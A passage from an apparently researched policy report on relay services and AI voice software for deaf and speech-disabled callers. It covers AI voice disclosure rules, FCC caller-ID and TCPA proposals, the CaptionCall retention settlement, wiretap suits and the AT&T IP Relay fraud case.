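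The app could make better use of those five seconds by showing only the phrases that changed. Kaliutau recommends putting the original phrase next to the edited sentence wherever the exact claim matters. A signed version of the new sentence might work better for a patient who reads English with difficulty, although an AI signer would add its own errors.

Neither kind of check covers the receptionist's reply, which the patient receives only in the software's version. De Meulder describes a deaf person who prefers a speech-to-text app to an interpreter at the doctor's because the app is more discreet. The app is accurate only some of the time, which leads to "moments of uncertainty" because the person knows that some of the text is wrong but not which part.

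The easiest way for a relay user to check a fact is to repeat it back. Feinberg and colleagues recommend that clinicians use a similar method, teach-back, in which patients say in their own words what they have understood. A relay user can do this unprompted by typing "So that's Thursday at nine-fourteen?" If the appointment is actually at nine-forty, the receptionist hears the wrong time and corrects it, whichever part of the chain caused the error. This works better than asking the receptionist to repeat the time, because the software might mishear "nine-forty" the same way again.

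This takes one extra turn and needs no new technology. It doesn't work for a complaint, because a receptionist who heard "I may have mentioned this before" has no reason to repeat it. The patient would need to see the words the software spoke to discover that "told you twice already" never reached the clinic.

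## Whether the other party must be told an AI is speaking

Read-back lets the patient see what the software said to the clinic. The receptionist gets no such record and may not know that software is speaking. A receptionist who thinks the voice is the patient's may read feelings into its tone, mistake a long pause for rudeness, or assume that the patient heard a spoken warning. But the patient may have a good reason not to explain, because an opening such as "this is a relay call" reveals a disability to a stranger before the patient has asked for an appointment.

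### Announcements and caller ID

In *A New Civil Right*, Strauss recalls that relay's planners disagreed in 1990 about how operators should identify themselves. "Hello" was fastest, but it might not be enough for someone who had never taken a relay call and would be puzzled by the delays.

NCDHHS warns clinics that practice still varies. A New York Relay leaflet, in Archtop Fiber's *Telecommunications Relay Services Info*, tells businesses that the words "This is New York Relay" mean the caller has a hearing loss or a speech disability. The announcement therefore explains the pauses in the call by disclosing something about the caller's body.

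Even before anyone picks up, caller ID can disclose that a call is relayed. Under current rules, a relay service that can send caller ID must transmit the relay center's number, 711 or the user's own number. The FCC introduced this requirement because people were rejecting relay calls that showed up as blocked or unavailable. In January 2026 it proposed removing the relay center's number as an option, since few people can tell it from any other toll-free number. Services would send the user's own number if there is one, and 711 if not.

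The FCC considers caller ID closest to functional equivalence when it shows the relay user's own number. The clinic would then see the patient's number, as it would if a hearing patient called, with no sign that the call came through a relay service. If the patient had no assigned number, caller ID would show 711, and anyone who recognized the code would know it was a relay call.

### How often people hang up

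The New York leaflet says people often hang up on relay calls because they expect a telemarketer. The closest thing to a measurement comes from paired tests in housing research. A deaf tester calls a landlord through relay, a hearing tester with similar qualifications calls about the same kind of apartment, and researchers compare the answers.

Dillman (2012), in *Study Finds Discrimination Against Deaf in Rental Housing*, reports on a study of the Washington, D.C., area by the Equal Rights Center, a group based in the city. In the study, 45% of relay users faced discrimination. Some landlords quoted them higher rents or misstated what was available. Others hung up and refused to answer when the relay user called back.

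The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Are You Listening Now* (2013) describes a national investigation with eleven member organizations. Multifamily Insiders' *Fair Housing for the Hearing Impaired* reports that the investigation involved 304 tests of 117 apartment complexes in 25 states, and that about one in four of those tested seemed to break the law in how they treated deaf callers. The ABA Journal's *Survey leads to multiple federal complaints of widespread discrimination against deaf renters* reports that some agents hung up as soon as they heard it was a relay call.

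The Houston Chronicle's *Deaf renters face discrimination in apartment searches* (2014) reports that, of 30 rental companies the Alliance and its partners investigated for systemic discrimination, 86% gave hearing callers more information and 70% quoted deaf callers higher rents. The story also describes a deaf woman who called an agent back after a short call. The agent said "I don't have time" and hung up. When she dialed again, she heard "Thank you" and then the dial tone.

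The US housing department, HUD, sponsored its own paired tests and also found that landlords were less likely to take relay calls than calls from hearing people.

These discrimination percentages count higher rents and missing information as well as hang-ups, so none of them is a hang-up rate. The tests are also about a decade old or more. And they can't show whether an agent hung up because they didn't want a deaf tenant or because they heard a stranger's voice followed by silence and assumed it was a sales call. An AI voice that never mentions relay might keep the first kind of agent on the line, but the silence while the user types would still put off the second.

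The FCC has responded mostly by reminding businesses of the law. Under the heading "Don't Hang Up!", it tells businesses that deal with the public by telephone that the Americans with Disabilities Act requires them to accept relay calls too. The National Association of the Deaf's *Message to Businesses* uses the same slogan and reports a growing number of refusals. Both documents also mention relay fraud, which gave some businesses a reason other than prejudice to be suspicious. In its 2020 letter to businesses, the association says they must respond to relay calls "in the same manner" as to calls from hearing people.

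These duties are easier to enforce when the business knows it has refused a relay call. A receptionist who hangs up after hearing "This is New York Relay" has clearly refused one, but a receptionist who hangs up after an unexplained synthetic voice and fourteen seconds of silence can plausibly say the call seemed to be a robocall. A patient who doesn't mention the relay service avoids some prejudice but may have a weaker complaint if the clinic hangs up.

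### Relay that nobody announces

Some companies now advertise calls made without an announcement. MyRelay's *Make a call in under 60 seconds* describes a browser app for deaf, hard-of-hearing and speech-disabled people. The user picks one of six AI voices and types, and the app speaks the words to the other party and transcribes the reply. The app resembles automated IP Relay, but MyRelay was not one of the three IP Relay companies the FCC listed in January 2026.

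The company promises normal caller ID, with no relay label and no operator introduction. It says the person who answers hears a natural voice, and adds, "That's all they need to know." It also says that "Most people can't tell it's AI", but offers no test results to support this.

This offer is attractive to a deaf patient who has had clinics hang up, because the receptionist hears a request for an appointment first and may never learn that the patient is deaf. But MyRelay also says that the other person hears only a brief pause while the user types, "just like they would in any normal conversation". The patient's usual message takes nearly fourteen seconds to type. If the receptionist thinks the caller is speaking in their own voice, a pause that long may seem even stranger than it would if an operator had explained the call.

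### Laws on artificial voices

The main US federal law on artificial voices in phone calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). It generally requires callers to get the recipient's consent before calling a cellphone or home line with "an artificial or prerecorded voice".

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the state's primary. The FCC ruled soon afterward that the TCPA covers AI-generated voices. The ruling was a response to mass calling, but read literally, it also applies when a deaf person calls a friend's cellphone and types a message for a synthetic voice to read.

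A call may fall under the law even if a person controls every word. The FCC had earlier decided that the law covers "soundboard" calls, in which a live agent chooses recorded clips to play. A call to the clinic's ordinary business line would probably not need consent, since the consent rule covers homes, cellphones and certain other specified lines. But many plumbers and babysitters answer on a cellphone, so calls to them might need it.

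Consent and disclosure are separate duties. Announcing an AI voice does not mean the person agreed to the call, and someone who did agree to automated calls may not know that a particular voice is synthetic. Existing FCC rules require artificial-voice callers to identify themselves at the start of the call, but not to describe the technology.

California's bot law, enacted in 2018, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an automated online account, so it is a poor fit for a telephone call about an appointment.

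Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is much broader. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty was to apply from August 2, 2026. An AI that books appointments by itself clearly fits this description. Typed relay is harder to classify, because the receptionist is arguably talking to the patient through the software, not to the software.

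Another paragraph of Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a form that machines can detect, except when the system does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. This exception concerns hidden marks, not spoken announcements, but unlike the US consent rule, it distinguishes software that relays a message from software that changes it.

### The exemption for disabled callers

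In August 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* proposed requiring callers who use an AI-generated voice to say so clearly at the beginning of each call. The proposed definition covered any tool that uses computation to process language and produce an artificial voice, so it would have treated a voice reading a patient's exact words much like a robocall with an AI-written script.

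The same document proposed an exemption from the TCPA's consent and identification requirements for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice on telephone calls, whether or not the technology involves AI. The FCC wanted to keep the law from discouraging useful tools. The calls could not contain advertising or telemarketing, but callers would not have to prove a disability. The FCC thought that requiring proof could burden callers and invade their privacy, and it saw no reason yet to expect abuse.

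The FCC also decided against a fixed limit on the number of calls because it would force disabled people to count them. It reasoned that the ban on telemarketing would keep the number down. It described the exempt calls as ones on which the disabled person is "present and communicating". That description does not seem to fit a deaf user who sends KallyAI to book a dental cleaning and reads the result later, even though the user's disability qualifies.

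Public comment closed in October 2024, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted either the disclosure rule or the exemption. Draft rules in the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), circulated that September, still start from the principle that artificial-voice calls need prior consent unless they are exempt or concern an emergency. The legal status of the typed call to a friend's cellphone therefore seems as uncertain as before.

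Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) describes a petition by the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political callers use artificial voices in calls to cellphones without the recipient's consent. They could call each person up to three times in 30 days and would have to let people opt out. The petition was still pending on October 20, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

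If the FCC grants it, relay users may bear some of the harm. People who get more unwanted calls in fluent synthetic voices will probably hang up on such voices sooner, and they may not be able to tell a deaf patient's typed call from the others.

### What disclosure does to trust

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu, 2019) reports the most relevant experiment on telephone calls. A company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a human worker or a voice chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers did when it didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed this before the conversation.

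People have heard many more AI voices since then, and customers have little reason to stay on the line with any salesperson. A clinic wants to fill its appointments, so the same announcement would probably hurt a patient less. But the experiment shows how much a caller can lose by disclosing the AI at the start, even when the rest of the conversation is just as good.

When a person uses AI only to help with the wording, the listener's reaction seems to depend on whether they suspect it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reviews earlier studies with opposite results. In one, AI-suggested replies made people trust their conversation partners more, perhaps because the suggestions were warmer. In another, people thought less of messages when they believed AI had helped.

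In an experiment by Huq and colleagues, a language model's suggestions made political conversations more positive and made people with different opinions more likely to stay in the same group, although many participants used few or none of the suggestions. The 711 participants argued about divisive topics, such as whether schools should ban discussion of gender, in 80 online sessions. They talked in groups of three or four for four rounds of three minutes and could switch groups. In some sessions, the model suggested messages that took the other members' views into account. Telling people to write in the same considerate way, without suggestions, had no detectable effect on who stayed with whom.

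The researchers did not test whether disclosure would have changed this. But if AI wording can affect whether people want to keep talking to each other, the listener has some interest in knowing when it is used. A receptionist who warms to a polite patient, for example, may be responding partly to the software's wording.

An honest label therefore puts the patient at a disadvantage. An app that polishes the patient's words might get a friendlier response only as long as the receptionist doesn't suspect AI is involved. But the people in these studies used AI for convenience and could have managed without it. A receptionist might be more generous toward someone who can't speak on the telephone any other way, or might react like the landlords who hung up on relay users.

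### The dispute over labels

The disability-rights objection to mandatory disclosure is that hearing people do not have to start a call by describing their bodies or their equipment. A deaf person who makes ten calls a day would have to do so ten times, often to people who do not need to know. Functional equivalence is supposed to give deaf people calls similar to those of hearing people, and the housing tests suggest that disclosure can make the calls worse.

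A label that mentions AI can also lead the receptionist to think the software chose the words, the mistake Frisch and colleagues warned about. The FCC asked whether a special tone or an icon might work better than a spoken statement. A tone would take less time but would still mark every call, and a receptionist who didn't know what it meant might hang up.

Even if a caller is exempt from announcing an AI voice, the other party might soon find out anyway. The FCC's 2024 document describes software that listens for AI voices during a call and warns the person who answered, and another system that would mark recordings of human speech as genuine. The FCC asked whether such tools might block legitimate calls from disabled people. If the clinic's phone displays "possible AI voice", the patient loses the benefit of the exemption before having a chance to explain.

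Consumer advocates can reply that the receptionist has no way to tell a deaf patient from a swindler who uses the same voice. A dishonest caller could claim an exemption that requires no proof. The FCC asked whether scammers might exploit it.

A label rule gives regulators something simple to enforce, though it would not stop someone who already intends to lie. Proving that a caller lacked consent or left out a required statement is much easier than proving how the caller meant to affect an election. The political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls was acquitted of criminal voter suppression, Swenson reports, but still faced fines and civil damages connected with federal law. In an earlier case, the FCC fined two men about $5.1 million under the TCPA over robocalls that falsely warned people against voting by mail.

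The strongest answer to the worry about scams may be to limit the exemption to people who are, in the FCC's phrase, "present and communicating." A person who types every sentence can hold only one slow conversation at a time, so anyone who wants to reach thousands of voters would have to let software choose the words and would lose the exemption. This condition wouldn't stop a swindler who types to one victim at a time, possibly using a clone of a relative's voice. A ban on imitating a real person without permission would address that more directly than requiring every deaf caller to disclose the AI, and it would still let people who are losing their speech use a copy of their own voice.

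### Who would be wrong about what

When a synthetic voice reads the patient's typed words, the receptionist may wrongly believe that the patient is speaking aloud and can hear. The receptionist may then talk over a pause or rely on a sympathetic tone that the patient's screen doesn't show. But the request, the complaint and any promise are still the patient's, so the receptionist is not wrong about what the patient wants or who has agreed to it.

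The patient can prevent most of that trouble by starting with "I'm typing my answers, so please give me a few seconds," which mentions neither AI nor deafness. Some receptionists will guess the reason. The patient should be able to choose this opening, a fuller one that mentions relay, or none. If the receptionist asks, "Am I talking to a real person?", the software should pass the question to the patient, like any other, and let the patient answer. The case for an exemption from AI labels is strongest for typed relay.

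Rewording introduces a different mistake, since the receptionist may think the patient chose words that the software had softened. A new sentence that the patient has read and approved is the patient's own statement, like a letter that a friend helped to write. If the patient hasn't seen it, a label such as "AI may have edited this message" is a poor remedy, because the receptionist would know that something might be wrong but not what, and would still record the wrong complaint. It would be better to show the patient the sentence before the software says it.

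Sometimes the other party cares who wrote the words. A patient who shouted at a receptionist may ask an app to write an apology, and the receptionist may accept it partly because the patient seems to have put some thought into it. Few people would want a law requiring disclosure here, since people also copy apologies from greeting cards, but the app shouldn't claim that the patient wrote the apology unaided.

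A translated call needs an announcement more often, and the announcement usually helps the patient too. If the software picks the wrong Spanish word for "appointment", a receptionist who knows the call is being translated will suspect an error and ask. Otherwise the patient may seem confused, or rude if the software chose the familiar form of address. The software could say in Spanish, "I'm translating for the caller, so please tell me if anything is unclear." This tells the receptionist that the patient doesn't speak Spanish, which would soon have become clear anyway, but reveals nothing about a disability.

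On a delegated call, the receptionist can be wrong about whether the patient is following the conversation. Suppose the receptionist says, "If the chest pain comes back before Thursday, don't wait for the appointment, call 911." A patient on a typed relay call would see those words on screen, but a patient who has delegated the call may be in a meeting and later receive only "Thursday, 9:40". The receptionist thinks the patient has heard the warning, so doesn't repeat it.

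The receptionist may also spend time reassuring a caller that has no feelings, or accept a promise the software has no authority to make. Agency law sometimes lets an agent conceal whom it represents, but a human agent understands that a warning about chest pain is urgent and can call the patient at once. The software should therefore begin with something like "I'm an AI calling for a patient, who isn't on the line." It should give the same answer whenever the receptionist asks, even if the patient has told it to pass as human.

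The disability-rights objection is much weaker here. Hearing people use Gemini and similar services to call businesses, so the announcement doesn't suggest that the patient is deaf. An exemption for deaf users would also leave the receptionist with the same false belief that the patient had heard the warning. A deaf patient who doesn't want to announce an AI can type the call instead, though typing takes more time and effort. That is too much for some patients, including the one who uses a single switch and types two words a minute. That patient could delegate the routine part of the call but stay connected and read the receptionist's words on the screen. The software would then say, "I'm an AI helping with this call, and the patient is reading what you say."

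## What the intermediary may remember

When a relay call about chest pain ends, the operator and the relay company are not allowed to keep any record of what the patient and the receptionist said. An AI service that handles the same call may well keep a transcript of both sides. The patient might want one, for instance to reread the advice about calling 911, but it would also contain the receptionist's words, even though nobody asked the receptionist for permission to keep them.

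### What a relay service has to forget

The confidentiality rule in the current eCFR bans disclosure "regardless of content" and bans keeping any record "beyond the duration of a call". An operator can't tell a spouse about the call, and the company can't save its text to train new operators.

If a state made businesses keep transcripts of medical calls for two years, a relay company there would still have to delete them. A subpoena can compel an operator to testify, but the operator could testify only from memory, since there should be no transcript. Deleting transcripts protects both ordinary callers and some criminals.

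The ban on records covers the content of calls, but not the fact that they took place. To get paid from the national relay fund, a company must report both telephone numbers for each call, the operator's identification number, and the start and end of the conversation to the nearest second. It must keep this billing data for five years. Anyone who saw that a patient had called a cancer clinic, a life insurer and a lawyer on the same morning could guess a lot about the patient's situation without knowing what was said.

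### Memory at the user's request

The exception for speech-to-speech relay (STS) exists because repeating things can be exhausting. Suppose an STS user is calling pharmacies to find one that has a particular drug in stock. Getting the drug's name and dose across may take several minutes on every call. The user can ask the operator to remember these details for the next pharmacy, or the operator can offer to. The operator must discard them after the last call in the series.

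STS users can also have the relay center keep a list of the people they call. The user gives a name, and the operator repeats it and states the number. If the user changes companies, the old company must transfer the list to the new one. Most other relay users can store frequently called numbers under short names.

Relay rules therefore allow some memory, but only of contacts the user chooses to store or of details needed for one errand. An AI assistant could likewise keep the clinic's number and the patient's date of birth for as long as the patient wants, and discard the receptionist's remarks once the appointment is settled. Some assistants instead save details from a conversation on their own and keep them until the user finds and deletes them. Under the STS rule, the user would have to ask for this or agree to it first.

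The duty to transfer the list would be useful for AI too. A patient whose assistant has stored years of names, preferences and medical details may stay with a bad service because starting again elsewhere would be too much work.

### Interpreters who work from home

Someone in the next room could overhear a video relay interpreter who works from home. The FCC's 2021 rules let home interpreters handle up to half of a company's call minutes and required them to have three years' experience. Since October 2024, the limit has been 80%, and new home interpreters have needed only one year's experience.

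The interpreter must have a separate, secure workspace that nobody else may enter during working hours, with an effective way to prevent eavesdropping and a secure connection to the company's network. The company inspects the home before the first call and monitors the workstation remotely afterward. It must also make unannounced visits to at least 5% of home workstations each year. At that minimum, an interpreter could expect a random visit about once in twenty years, so the company has to rely mainly on the first inspection and the remote monitoring.

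The company keeps records about each workstation for at least five years, but it isn't allowed to keep the content of calls. A supervisor can review when an interpreter was working but can't replay a conversation to find out whether someone else was in the room.

With automated relay, an interpreter's family can't overhear the call, but the call may pass through more companies. When ClearCaptions applied to use automatic captions, it told the FCC that it would send the other party's audio to an outside speech recognition company, which would return the text. An inspector would need to know what the outside company's servers stored. The confidentiality rule names relay companies and operators but not their suppliers, so a supplier's duties depend largely on its contract with the relay company.

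### The calls CaptionCall kept

In June 2022 CaptionCall, a captioning company owned by Sorenson Communications, discovered that software errors had caused it to keep the content of calls after they ended. Some of that content had been stored for three years, according to an FCC press release reprinted in Telecompetitor's *FCC Announces $34.6M Settlement with CaptionCall* (2024). CaptionCall reported the problem itself, as it had to under a 2021 settlement over how it had signed up customers. It told the FCC that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed or disclosed the material.

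The FCC's *In the Matter of CaptionCall, LLC* (2024) sets out the terms of the agency's July settlement with CaptionCall. It does not give the number of calls or specify whether the company had kept audio, text or both.

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Repayment to the relay fund | $12 million |
| Civil penalty, paid to the Treasury | $5 million |
| Claims on the relay fund that the company gave up | $13.66 million |
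| Required spending on privacy and data protection | At least $4 million |

The punishment was lighter than the total of nearly $35 million suggests, because that figure includes about $13.2 million in claims that CaptionCall gave up and the fund had never paid. The settlement also covered other violations, such as billing for ineligible calls, so there is no way to tell how much the company paid for keeping conversations. None of the money went directly to the people whose conversations it kept.

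The changes the FCC required are more useful as a model. CaptionCall had to inventory its users' data, set a deletion deadline for each category and appoint a privacy officer. It also had to test whether new or modified software retained calls. Its new contracts had to require suppliers that handled user data to report any incident within three business days. The FCC counted unlawful retention as an incident even if nobody had looked at the data. Bloomberg Law's *Chevron's Demise Boosts Threat to FCC's Latest Privacy Focus* (2024) describes the settlement as the FCC's first to require a company to invest in new privacy and data protections.

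Most of these obligations expired after eighteen months, in January 2026. The settlement's definition of user data also excludes anything "aggregated, deidentified or anonymized", an exception that does not appear in the relay rule. This exception would be a large loophole for AI, because companies often train models on conversations after removing the names. A transcript about a rare disease and a small-town clinic may identify the patient even without a name.

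In *Grant of Certification for CaptionCall, LLC, to Provide Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone* (2025), the FCC approved the company for five more years, with both operators and automatic captions. The FCC acknowledged "significant concerns" about the earlier violations, but gave weight to CaptionCall's reporting of them and found no pattern in its annual audits that justified a refusal. Nobody had filed comments on the application.

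CaptionCall was under a clear legal ban, yet its errors went unnoticed for three years. A user can spot a misheard word on the screen, but a file that should have been deleted doesn't make the captions worse, so somebody has to look for it.

### Why AI services keep conversations

Some AI calling services keep a record because summaries and transcripts are part of what they sell. A company may also want old conversations to investigate complaints, catch abuse or train its next model.

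Recorded speech is valuable enough for a company to pay for. Google Cloud's first-generation speech recognition service charged business customers $0.024 a minute, or $0.016 if they let Google log the audio to improve its products. A developer who chose logging for a calling app would have cut its recognition costs by a third, partly by giving Google the speech of people on the other end of its users' calls.

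A court can require a company to keep conversations it intends to delete. In May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and they feared that people who had used it to get around paywalls would erase their chats. The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

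OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users who had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the publishers had flagged. A separate order later required OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

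If the clinic patient had used ChatGPT that summer to translate "told you twice already" and then deleted the chat, a court order in a dispute about newspaper articles would have required OpenAI to keep it. The order did not affect business customers with zero-data-retention contracts, because OpenAI stored none of their conversations. Their position was the closest to a relay user's, and they were better protected than users who had only a promise of deletion within 30 days.

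The outcome is less clear if a federal court orders a relay company to save its calls. The FCC's rule overrides state and local law, not federal court orders, but a judge would have to take into account that Congress told the FCC to ban records of relayed conversations. No such statute protects a person who types the same message into a general AI assistant.

A company's promises may not survive its sale or bankruptcy either. Stored conversations may be one of the assets a buyer wants, and a receptionist who never used the service would probably not hear about the sale.

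### Wiretap claims by the other party

Communications privacy laws restrict who may intercept, use or disclose a message, as EPIC's *Communications Privacy* explains. The federal wiretap law generally allows a recording if one party consents. California and some other states require everyone's consent to record confidential calls. A deaf patient's agreement to an app's terms therefore doesn't always cover the receptionist on the call.

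In the most relevant case, *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called customer service lines complained that Google's software had transcribed their conversations with human agents and suggested replies without their consent. Google argued that it was only a tool of the companies that used the software, much like a tape recorder, and that its terms barred it from training models on the calls without those companies' permission. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let the case proceed. She reasoned that Google could count as a third party to the calls if it was capable of using them for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so.

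That decision came early in the case and did not establish that Google had broken the law. Other judges have asked instead whether the software company actually used the conversation for its own purposes. In August 2025 another lawsuit accused Otter.ai, which makes an AI notetaker for online meetings, of recording people who had no Otter account and using their words to train its models.

The relay rule would help an AI company defend itself against such claims. Software that turns the receptionist's speech into text and then discards it resembles a hearing aid or a telephone more than a listener with its own interests. If the company is allowed to keep a record of the call and learn from it, the comparison is much weaker, even if the user relies on the software for the same reason.

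### The user's copy and the company's copy

A deaf patient has good reasons to want a transcript. Captions scroll away while the patient is typing, so the patient could miss an instruction from the receptionist, such as to fast before a blood test. A record of the two earlier calls would also show that the clinic had ignored the patient's requests.

The receptionist has interests too. The transcript may contain a careless joke, a complaint about a doctor, or another patient's name spoken in the background. Anyone on the telephone must accept that the other person may remember the call or take notes, but few would expect an unknown company to store their voice and use it to train software.

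Who holds the copy therefore matters. The FCC's ban on records applies to relay companies and operators, not to users, so it doesn't stop a patient from copying what appears on the screen. An AI relay app could save the text on the patient's phone at the patient's request and keep nothing on the company's servers. Saving text also intrudes less than recording audio, which preserves the receptionist's voice and hesitations and is more likely to break a state recording law.

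The patient's copy can still do harm if the patient posts it online to embarrass the receptionist, or if an abusive partner reads it on a shared phone. But hearing people's notes carry similar risks, and a ban on saving text would deprive deaf users of a useful record while hearing callers could still take notes.

On a delegated call, the case for a record is stronger because the patient has no other way to check the software's account. The software should tell the receptionist about the transcript at the start, when it announces that it is an AI. The company could send the transcript to the patient and delete its own copy once the patient has it, instead of keeping it in case it proves useful.

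### Processing on the phone

One technical way to follow the relay rule is to process both sides of the call on the user's phone, as Google's Live Relay project did. The telephone network still carries the call, but no captioning company receives it.

iPhones and Android phones already offer built-in captions. In its January 2026 proposal, the FCC asks whether captions for video relay should come from the relay service or from the user's equipment. If they came from the equipment, an error like CaptionCall's could still leave years of captions on the phone or in a forgotten online backup, but not on a relay company's servers.

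A phone has less memory and computing power than a data center, so it usually has to run a smaller, less accurate model. The difference may be slight on a clear line but larger with a strong accent or a noisy room. People with old or cheap phones would probably get the worst captions. Long calls also drain the battery. An app could let the patient choose a more accurate online model for a difficult call, as long as it made clear that the audio would leave the phone.

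The other approach is to process the call in a data center and delete everything when the call ends. The company holds the audio and text only in temporary memory and switches off any logs or crash reports that might copy them. To check this, a tester could place a call containing an invented phrase, such as "purple walrus invoice", then search the company's and its suppliers' storage for it. The FCC similarly required CaptionCall to test its software for retained calls, though it did not prescribe a method.

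Deletion makes it harder to audit a service. The FCC can check a bill against the times and numbers in the call records, but it can't check later whether the captions were accurate. Scripted test calls avoid this problem because the callers know they are taking part and the tester already has the correct text, though they won't reveal every failure on real calls.

Individual complaints are even harder to investigate. Suppose the captions showed the wrong time for an appointment and the patient missed it. Relay companies must log complaints and explain how they resolved them, but the company would have no record of the call to check. The same is true when a human operator makes the mistake.

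An AI service outside relay could add a button that lets the patient save a call before hanging up and send it in with a complaint. The company would keep that one call until it had dealt with the complaint, and could not use it for training. A relay company could not offer the button unless the FCC changed its rule, because outside STS the company may not keep a conversation even if the user asks it to.

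## When the intermediary may refuse, soften or intervene

Because relay companies keep no record of what people say, the operator may be the only outsider who knows that a caller made a threat or read out a stolen card number. US rules generally require the operator to keep relaying and tell nobody.

### Calls that operators would rather not relay

In 2004 the FCC described the worst calls it had heard about. Some users called relay only to abuse the operator. On other calls, both parties talked obscenely for the fun of hearing the operator repeat it. Users also asked operators to relay threats or discussions of crimes. A video interpreter might see domestic violence or child abuse on screen.

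Relay companies generally understood that they had to relay all of this. Some had asked the FCC in 1991 to excuse operators from "obscene or harassing calls", but the FCC held to its view of operators as conduits. A separate federal law bans obscene and harassing telephone calls, including relayed ones, and makes the caller liable. The FCC acknowledged that this law did not settle whether the operator could hang up.

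The verbatim rule is subject to laws on using telephone facilities for illegal purposes, but this exception is narrow. It appears in the paragraph on verbatim relay but not in the one that forbids refusing calls, and it does not require operators to listen for crimes. Operators have little reason to fear prosecution, since the FCC said in 1991 that operators doing their normal job would generally not count as knowingly involved in a caller's crime.

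In 2004 the FCC asked whether operators should be able to end abusive calls, but the rules still contain no general exception for such calls. That year it also rejected a request from Communication Service for the Deaf to let its video interpreters decline court hearings, depositions and police interrogations. The organization argued that interpreters could not prepare for these calls and might lack the credentials that state law required.

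*June 2004 TRS Report and Order* (Strauss, 2004) summarizes the FCC's reasons. The FCC compared an operator to a dial tone and said operators were not supposed to know what kind of call they were relaying. It also reasoned that if it allowed this exception, states might pass similar laws about medical calls. It added that operators have "no responsibility for whether the information they relay is received, or received accurately". That is hard to reconcile with its requirement that video interpreters be able to interpret accurately. A badly interpreted police interrogation could harm a deaf suspect more than a refused call would.

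The FCC's 2021 text requires video interpreters to hang up in one situation, when either party puts up a privacy screen or stops responding for more than five minutes. The rule doesn't apply to 911 calls or when someone is waiting on hold. The interpreter must first warn both parties, and may stay on the call if one of them responds. This requires the interpreter to judge whether anyone is there, but not whether the conversation is acceptable.

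### Emergency calls

Relay services must immediately transfer emergency calls to the right emergency center. In 2003 the FCC defined this as the center a direct 911 call from the same number would reach, which may not be the nearest one. Early video relay companies had a waiver because they could not tell where an internet caller was. Kelley Drye's *FCC Further Reforms IP CTS Program* mentions that internet caption services have duties to give the emergency center certain information and to start reconnecting a dropped call, though the FCC had temporarily waived parts of these duties.

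These duties begin when the user asks for emergency help, so if the patient tells the clinic that a pain has spread from the chest to the arm, the operator relays the words and leaves the receptionist to react. Hi-Line's operators could break confidentiality to save a life, but the federal rule contains no such exception.

### Stolen cards and silent operators

A typed call over an ordinary telephone line included the caller's number, but an IP Relay call reached the operator only as text from the internet. The operator therefore could not tell whether an IP Relay caller was a deaf person in Ohio or a hearing scammer overseas.

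In the usual scheme, described in the Federal Register (2006), a caller abroad used IP Relay to order easily resold goods from an American business, paid with a stolen card and had the goods shipped out of the country. The merchant heard only the operator's voice. The operator might well have recognized the scam but could neither refuse the call nor warn the merchant.

The FCC alerted businesses in 2004, and relay companies blocked some overseas calls, but the fraud did not seem to decline. Merchants who had lost money began to refuse relay orders, including those from deaf customers.

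In 2006 the FCC considered letting relay operators block or end suspicious calls, or warn the merchant. It listed signs of fraud, such as offering several card numbers, asking few questions about the product, not negotiating the price, or changing the delivery arrangements after the merchant approves the order. But a deaf customer may ask few questions because typing is slow, and may offer a second card because the first failed. If operators had acted on these signs, some honest customers would have lost their orders without learning why.

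### Registration and the AT&T suit

The FCC concentrated on checking callers' identities. In 2008 it required IP Relay and video relay users to register and receive an ordinary ten-digit telephone number. Companies had to verify each user's name and address, for example by mailing a postcard or checking identification on camera. Users also had to certify that they had a hearing or speech disability. So that nobody lost service during the change, the FCC let new users make calls while the company verified them. The registration deadline was November 12, 2009.

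Constance Lyttle, a former operator at one of AT&T's IP Relay centers, brought a whistleblower suit against the company, and the US government joined it in March 2012. In *United States Files Lawsuit Against AT&T in Telecommunications Relay Services Fraud Case*, the Justice Department alleges that AT&T feared its call volume would drop after the deadline for registering users, so it knowingly adopted a registration system that did not check whether users were in the United States. The department also alleges that fraudulent foreign callers made up as much as 95% of AT&T's call volume.

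The national relay fund paid about $1.30 a minute for these calls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. alleges fraud in AT&T Internet calling service for the deaf* (2012), AT&T received more than $16 million, which would cover about 12 million minutes at that rate.

In an April 2010 email, an AT&T manager discussed a fall in call volume but saw no cause for alarm yet, because the day before had been Easter Monday, a holiday in Nigeria (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Econlib, 2012). The remark suggests the manager knew where many of the calls came from.

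AT&T denied knowing of fraudulent calls. A spokesperson quoted in BetaNews' *AT&T scammed Feds for Nigerian scammers, DOJ says* argued that FCC rules required the company to "complete all calls by customers who identify themselves as disabled". This fairly described an operator's duty on a call, but it did not answer the charge that AT&T had deliberately failed to check who its customers were.

The court refused to dismiss the case on December 28, 2012 (Simmons, 2013, *Not a Happy New Year for AT&T*). Stop the Cap (2013) reports that AT&T agreed in November 2013 to pay another $3.5 million to settle the allegations. No trial therefore tested the 95% figure.

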